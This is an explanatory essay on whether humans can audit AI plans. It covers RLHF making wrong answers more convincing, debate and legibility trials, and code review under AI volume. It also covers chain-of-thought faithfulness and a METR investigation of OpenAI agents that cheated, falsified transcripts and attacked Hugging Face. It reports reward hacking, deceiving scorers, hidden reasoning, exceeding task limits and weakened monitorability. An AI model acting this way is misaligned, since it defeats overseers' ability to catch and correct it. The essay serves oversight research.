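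The second player was new to chess and lost. His advisers were rated around 1900 on Chess.com. He said afterwards that he was sure one particular adviser had been lying. Yet when time was running out, he took a rook on that adviser's suggestion, although the honest adviser insisted it was a horrible blunder. The computer then captured his queen. The honest adviser had struggled to explain anything more than a move or two ahead to a beginner, while the liars could rely on general advice.

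The organiser never arranged a third game. Two games are too few to establish a success rate, and the beginner who lost had less experience, faced stronger liars and struggled with chess notation. Still, Alex chose well without knowing whom to trust, while the beginner chose badly even though he distrusted the right person. An auditor who correctly suspects a system may still approve its plan if she doesn't have time to work out what is wrong with it.

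### Training on approval

The liars in these games meant to deceive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied whether a common training method can produce misleading answers without anyone intending it. Developers using this method collect people's ratings of a language model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and reward the first model for answers that the second predicts people will rate highly.

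In one of Wen and colleagues' two tasks, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test inputs. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. A pilot study had shown that people also relied mostly on simple tests.

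After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, but the share of correct answers hardly changed.

| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general user preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
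| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training. On the reading questions in the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance.

The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort doesn't explain this. But these programs were more tangled and harder to read, so the students had to rely on their tests, and wrong programs often passed all of those tests. In one example, the students' tests found errors only in the earlier model's program, even though it passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's program passed 26.8%. On the reading questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often.

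Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe. It did little better than guessing, although the same method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

Wen and colleagues used small models and gave reviewers little time, so an expert with a week might do much better. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead of human approval, wrong answers misled people far less often. Developers can do this for programs with good tests. For a plan that nobody can safely test, human approval may be the only reward available, and the results suggest that training on it can make the plan's mistakes harder to find.

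### An assistant that is usually right

Evaluators might do better if they could question the system. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat with an unreliable language model while answering difficult questions. The people did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed those data and found that people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer the factual questions correctly. A less encouraging explanation is that participants may have succeeded mostly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's word on the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything they know.

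Recchia and colleagues then ran their own trial with 192 people on subjects few of them would know: medicine, two kinds of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four questions with two options each. The assistant had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Their accuracy was 55% before they talked to the assistant and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by copying its original answers.

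The assistant's wrong answers matter more to an auditor than the overall score. The assistant got 192 questions wrong, and people reached the right answer on 72 of them. In 20 of those cases, the assistant switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from what it said, or both. The overall score implies that people also rejected about 18% of its right answers.

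Out of every 100 answers, then, this kind of review would stop about nine bad ones, reject 13 good ones and let 16 bad ones through. If rejecting a good answer were as harmful as accepting a bad one, it would be better to accept all the assistant's answers without review. If a bad answer could kill people and rejecting a good one only cost money, the review would be worth having, but nobody should rely on it alone.

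Half the participants first read the assistant's arguments for both options. This made them more accurate when the assistant was wrong but gave no significant benefit overall. In another study, people became more confident in a system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out how its advice turned out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five tricky questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, with an AI assistant. It argued for the right answer every time with some people and for the wrong answer every time with others. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without this feedback, the inaccurate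 assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%.

A reviewer of weekly delivery routes soon learns which ones failed, but the results of a vaccination programme take so long to arrive that a different AI system will probably be writing the plans by then.

### Debates over a hidden text

In debate, a second system argues against the first, so the judge doesn't have to find every flaw herself. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial in its favour. Two language models argued for different answers to a question about a story that they could read and the judge could not. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without one.

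These judges had not seen the story, but anyone who can read could have answered the questions given enough time with it, and a debater could win by quoting the decisive sentence. A chess player who doubts an engine's bishop retreat can already see the whole position but may not understand it well enough to judge the move, and a quotation can't resolve her doubt.

Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind had weak language models judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage was smaller in Kenton's study than in the trials with hidden texts. When the judges could see everything the debaters saw, they didn't consistently do better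 with debate than by answering alone.

Elasky and colleagues looked for when debate does help such judges. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a critic using the same model said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, then judged whether the solution was right. In one of the five pairs of models, the judge was checking work it usually couldn't do, since it solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, while the stronger model solved 62.5%.

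The researchers scored the judges on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points compared with consultancy in three of the five pairs, although in one of these the gain was only 7 points with simpler instructions. The judges improved mainly because they accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference, so a single independent criticism gave most of the benefit.

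This fits Christiano's view of checking, but criticisms of programs are much easier to check than the criticism that a new drug will cause cancer in twenty years. A judge can check a criticism of a program by working through the input on which the program fails.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 people without expertise, in experiments covering ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. In one example, people had to decide whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

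People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. A single adviser made no real difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Even after a debate, people chose the wrong answer about 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A weighted vote among several human judges worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The results with AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that could be due to chance. Developers who replace human judges with cheaper AI ones can't assume that debate will help the AI judges equally. Training may also improve or worsen the result. Carro and colleagues cite one recent experiment in which training with debate reduced cheating, and another in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

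### When the gap in ability grows

A method that works with today's models may fail with much stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) treats oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and gives each side an Elo rating, as in chess. Under the standard formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points out of eleven. The study tests models of different strengths in four games and measures how performance in each depends on a model's general ability. One game was debate, and in another the overseer had to find a harmful flaw that the other side had hidden in a program.

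Engels then considered a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one and, if the stronger model passes, it checks the next. For a system 400 points above the first overseer, the estimated chance of success was about 52% with debate and less than 14% in each of the other games. The chances were lower still for stronger systems.

These figures depend on how well the games represent real oversight and on whether the trends continue beyond the models in the study. A better method could also change them. Still, they suggest that developers need to repeat trials with judges whenever the systems improve, because a 90% success rate this year would be weak evidence about a much more capable system.

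### Solutions written for the checker

Developers can also train a system to write solutions that are easier to check. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school mathematics problems. They trained a strong model to write correct solutions in one role and wrong solutions meant to look correct in another. They trained a smaller model to tell the two apart, and rewarded the strong model in both roles for convincing the smaller one that the solution was correct.

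As training went on, people with limited time got better at checking the model's solutions when its role was helpful (to give correct solutions) and worse when its role was deceptive (to give wrong ones). So the training made the helpful role's solutions clearer and the deceptive role's errors more convincing. An auditor would have to know which role a system was playing before she could take clear writing as a good sign.

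The model trained to write clearly also solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this by having one model solve the problem and training a second to translate the solution into a form that is easier to check. The paper reports that this improved legibility without reducing accuracy, but it leaves careful trials with human readers to future work.

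Such translation seems promising when a plan's justification is good but badly written, but a chess move may have no short justification to translate.

Nearly all these trials are limited to problems that somebody can already check, because researchers need to know the right answer to score a judge. The solutions are also short. Nobody asked the judges to approve a plan with a thousand steps or one whose effects would appear years later.

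Wrong answers were also common in the trials. In Recchia and colleagues' study, one in four of the assistant's answers was wrong, and the participants knew to expect some errors. If only one in 1,000 of a system's plans were harmful, a reviewer who approved everything would be right 99.9% of the time. She would get little practice at catching harmful plans and have little incentive to read closely.

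### Code review at twice the volume

Software companies offer some evidence about what reviewers do when they have a lot of work to check and most of it is good. A programmer usually proposes a change to a company's software by submitting a *pull request*, which colleagues can read and comment on before somebody merges it into the product. If the change causes trouble, the company can revert (undo) it.

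*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to double their output with AI tools within a year, and they did so in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and by the end of the study the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

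The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The reviewers probably could have written much of this code themselves, so they lacked time more than ability.

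Yet the usual signs of trouble didn't appear. The company merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, and the share that were reverts fell slightly. A manager could conclude that the missing human reviews had never been necessary.

But a revert happens only if somebody notices a defect and decides to undo the change. Suppose a company receives 100 changes a month, ten of them with serious defects. Reviewers catch six of the ten, and users notice two of the remaining four. The company reverts those two, or 2% of all changes, and the other two go unnoticed. A year later it receives 200 changes a month, 20 of them with serious defects. The reviewers are now hurried and catch only eight. Users notice four of the remaining 12, and the company reverts them. The revert rate is still 2%, but eight defective changes go unnoticed instead of two.

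Developers may also fix a defect with a new change instead of reverting the old one. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones made by AI. But in the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature for the same part of the code. This is weak evidence that AI wasn't introducing many new mistakes.

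The merge rate is an even weaker measure of quality, because reviewers who approve changes without reading them also keep it high. All these measures cover a short period, so they would miss a security hole that nobody has exploited yet, or code that becomes harder to maintain every year.

Quality may really have held up, perhaps because the AI tools made fewer mistakes than people or because the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch. Human reviewers also remained active. After the company set its target, they wrote about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on comparable ones, and the AI-written changes took about 20% longer to merge. He et al. conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out hidden problems. The company could measure how well reviewers are doing by planting known defects in some changes, under safe conditions, and counting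 how many they catch.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, worry about the same trend at the companies that build AI systems. They found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They think the amount of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before experts lose the ability to understand it.

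Under one proposal, independent auditors would pick important pieces of work and question the people responsible, who would have to explain the work without help from AI. If they couldn't, any development that depended on the work would stop until they could. The auditors wouldn't expect anyone to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably. A team could therefore pass by explaining its code and experiments correctly, even if the model it had trained was planning something no one on the team had noticed.

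## Do a language model's written steps show the plan it follows?

If a model is planning something its team hasn't noticed, the plan may appear in its written output. Recent language models write out step-by-step reasoning, also called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and it can run to many pages. AlphaZero's network, by contrast, gives an auditor only a number such as +0.4. A language model planning a vaccination programme might write that the northern district's cold store is too small, so vans should go there twice a week. A reviewer can phone the district to check this. If the model wrote that it would exaggerate demand to get a bigger budget, she could stop the plan before anyone acted on it.

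An auditor can rely on this text only if it is *faithful*, legible, and short enough to read before the plan goes ahead. It is faithful if the steps reflect what actually led to the answer, and legible if she can follow each step. An explanation can be short and clear but have nothing to do with why the model chose a plan, and a faithful record may be a billion words long, which is too much for her to read in time.

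### Why a model might have to write its plan down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues for reading a model's written steps, because on hard tasks the model may have to reason in writing. The paper has 41 authors, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

A language model produces each token by passing information through a fixed series of layers. If a calculation needs more steps in a row than the layers allow, the model can't finish it before writing the next token. But once the model writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of its input, and the calculation can continue from there. People use paper in the same way. Someone can multiply 6 by 7 in her head, but to multiply two ten-digit numbers she has to write down the intermediate results, and anyone looking at the paper can see how far she has got.

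So a model might be able to act on a simple intention without writing anything about it, but need to write down much of a long plan. Xu and colleagues' results on the counting task are consistent with this, since their probes couldn't find the answer inside the model until it had finished counting in its text.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that developers could lose this advantage if they change the rewards used in training or switch to *latent reasoning*, in which a model carries intermediate results forward as lists of numbers instead of words. The MONA loan experiment illustrates the danger from rewards. In it, a model kept using applicants' nationality although its text almost never mentioned it. If developers reward reasoning that looks good to a reviewer, the model may learn to write what reviewers like while choosing its answers in some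 other way. Process supervision carries the same risk.

### Planted hints

A model that has to write down its calculations can still leave out other things that influence it. In 2025 a team at Anthropic measured these omissions with a test that works roughly as follows.

1. A model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It gets the same question again with a hint that favours a particular option, such as a remark that an expert believes the answer is C.
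3. If the model switches to C, the researchers conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of hint-influenced answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the Anthropic team found a rate of 25% for the company's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer and no sign of the hint. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer, so the models weren't omitting the hint to save space. The team also trained models with reinforcement learning in settings where following the hint earned a reward. The models learned to follow it but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

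Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and more explicit hints, all pointing to wrong answers. Five kinds of written hint changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and varied considerably with the kind of hint, but model size barely predicted it.

| What the hint claims | Share of influenced answers that acknowledge it |
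|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A tag in the question's data gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged hints that look like cheating more often than other hints, which is mildly encouraging. But the Anthropic team's 2% figure shows that this may not last once training rewards the cheating.

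These percentages also depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier score. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference. In the same study, a method that began with a keyword search found that 97.3% of answers influenced by the professor acknowledged him. The figure was 53.9% when another language model judged whether the reasoning depended on his opinion. A keyword search counts an answer as acknowledging the professor even if the model writes "the professor says C, but I'll work it out myself" and then invents an argument for C.

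An auditor also needs the model's reasoning, because the final answer leaves out much more than the reasoning does. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the answer did in 28.6%. One OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time and never in its answers.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it in ordinary questions, partly by checking whether models contradict themselves. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and "yes" again when asked in a separate conversation whether B is longer than A, with a different argument each time. At least one of the arguments is wrong, and a tendency to answer "yes" may explain both answers better than either argument does. Models that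 write out long reasoning before answering were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

None of this refutes Korbak and colleagues. Copying an answer from a hint is easy, so a model can do it without written steps, while it may be unable to plan the rebuilding of a water supply without them. But a small influence can determine which long plan a model chooses. A model might write twenty accurate pages comparing pipe suppliers and still choose one because its name appeared in the instructions. A reader could learn from those pages how the plan works, but not why the model preferred it.

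If an auditor can check the suppliers' prices and delivery dates herself, she can judge the argument for the plan without knowing how the model arrived at it. She needs the written reasoning to be faithful when she has to take some of the claims on trust, or when she wants to know what the model is aiming at. Even then, it may not have to be perfectly faithful. Young cites an argument by Bowen Baker of OpenAI and others that written reasoning can help people catch misbehaviour as long as it tends to correlate with that misbehaviour. A monitor that detects a model's bad intentions seven times in ten is useful, but a plan it doesn't flag could still be unsafe.

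### Reasoning that is hard to read

When reinforcement learning rewards only correct answers, a model can get full reward without writing clearly. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, researchers trained small models on mathematics problems under different conditions. Several of these conditions, especially those that made token choice more random, produced models that solved the problems accurately while writing strings of nonsensical tokens. Some of the same odd tokens appeared in different answers and even in separately trained models.

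The nonsense could have been a private code, which would have made the models harder to audit. But the text usually also contained a small amount of readable reasoning that was enough to solve the problem, so the researchers think the models had probably not learned to reason in code. If so, a reader could skip the nonsense without missing any of the reasoning, but she would need some way to know that.

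It is hard to test whether odd text helps a model answer correctly. One approach is to give a model a finished piece of reasoning and see how often it then gets the right answer. In an informal test of this kind, the model QwQ gave more correct answers when the reasoning was less legible, but the difference disappeared after controlling for length. Gibberish can also come from a badly configured copy of a model. Early reports that DeepSeek-R1 often wrote gibberish were based on a copy hosted by one company. Another company's copy wrote almost none on the same questions and got more of them right, and the researcher behind the original result accepted that the hosting had probably contaminated it.

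Training a model to write clearly may lower its performance, so a company competing on performance may not want to do it. DeepSeek's engineers rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, because it tended to mix several, and reported that its performance dropped. OpenAI's earlier training for legible solutions to school mathematics also reduced performance.

Developers could at least track the problem. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that a language model rate reasoning for legibility and for *coverage*, which is whether the text contains everything a reader needs to reach the answer. This takes little enough compute to do often. However, the rating model may mistake difficult reasoning for nonsense. It may also understand text that people can't, in which case the auditor has to trust an AI system's translation.

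### 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages

In August 2026, investigators at OpenAI had to trust AI readers for a different reason. They had far more text than people could read. In July, OpenAI had set tens of thousands of AI agents (language models that can run programs) to work on ExploitGym, a collection of computer security exercises. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a place to leave messages for one another and posted over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

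*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, explains how outsiders tried to reconstruct what had happened. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and written reasoning, often over many millions of tokens. Even if the average was only two million tokens, the transcripts would contain about two billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 60 years to read them.

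So the investigators had OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading.

1. They ran it over all the transcripts twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. It rated each passage it found from 1 to 5 for importance.
2. Other copies of the model studied the top-rated passages and some random ones, and wrote reports on them. These came to well over a thousand pages.
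3. The investigators read selected passages and messages themselves and checked what they could.

The analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing. The investigators also had to check whether they had the right transcripts. An earlier set of about 285 had covered only around 30% of the messages about the attack. To check the final set, they picked 100 messages at random and had the AI agents look for the action that posted each one. The search found 93 of these actions and the likely source of most of the others. METR concluded that agents in the set produced well over 95% of the activity on the message board.

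The investigators learned a lot from the written reasoning. Many of the exercises were impossible, and agents that noticed this looked for ways to cheat. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, Sol classified 97 as wanting information about the program they expected to score their work. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but one dismissed this concern, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

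These agents wrote down intentions that a monitor could have recognised. Many planned to falsify the record of their actions to fool the scoring program, but showed no intention of falsifying their reasoning, even though a program with the whole transcript could have read that too. METR isn't sure why, but one explanation it offers is that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning. That explanation would support the advice not to reward reasoning for how it looks.

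The agents' beliefs could be wrong, however. They worked hard to fool a scorer they thought would read their transcripts, but OpenAI wasn't using one. Someone who learned about the exercise only from the agents' reasoning would also have believed the scorer existed.

Many of the messages were also hard to follow. The one that started the main message board read "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". It meant that the security flaw in the agent's exercise produced output that no other part of the program used, and that the agent wanted suggestions. METR worked this out from the agent's transcript. Other agents often seemed to understand such messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar exercises. The investigators never worked out what some phrases meant.

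The AI readers added mistakes of their own. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it a harmless-sounding description. Sol's report didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy of Sol review the case, it said the first copy might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

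About 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves copies of Sol. METR saw no sign that Sol lied in its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. A first search for deception missed that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. A later search found small, experimental falsifications in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but missed others. METR thinks larger falsifications are unlikely because it would have expected to see intermediate attempts.

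No single document set out the agents' plan, either. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that originated with that agent. Each agent could have recorded its own job faithfully without knowing what the job was for. The investigators had to match messages with the agents that wrote and read them before they could see the larger projects. Those projects kept changing as results came in, so reading everything on the first day wouldn't have revealed the attack.

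METR explained events after they happened, but an audit of a plan has to happen before the plan is carried out. The main message board opened late on 8 July, and by the afternoon of 11 July hundreds of agents were attacking Hugging Face. Human auditors would have had less than three days, half the time METR's team spent on site with AI help. Automated monitors could have read the transcripts as the agents wrote them and alerted people to the clearest statements, which is more realistic than a full review of this much text. Those people would still depend on the monitors to flag what mattered.

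### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra

Monitors of this kind may find less in newer models. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, and said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra is less likely to write down information that would incriminate it, and has more control over what its reasoning contains. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports the decline across most output lengths. Gizmodo noted that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues had co-written a paper a year earlier that called written reasoning a "fragile" safeguard.

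The worrying findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection. The company found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. It also says Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

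Fewer flags suggest better behaviour only if the monitors are as likely as before to notice misbehaviour. As with the reverts at the software company, a low count can also mean that more problems go unnoticed. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, but if the monitors rely partly on written reasoning, the flags alone can't show that it does. OpenAI says the results show the need for auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

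According to Fortune (2026), Astra's design also alarmed several safety experts because it uses *looped Transformers*, networks that pass information through some of the same layers repeatedly. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow their models' reasoning, though they didn't necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor. Each extra loop lets a model do more work before it has to write anything. With enough loops, a model might complete a long plan before writing its first word, and the argument that hard tasks force models to reason in text would no longer apply to it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the 2025 paper, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.
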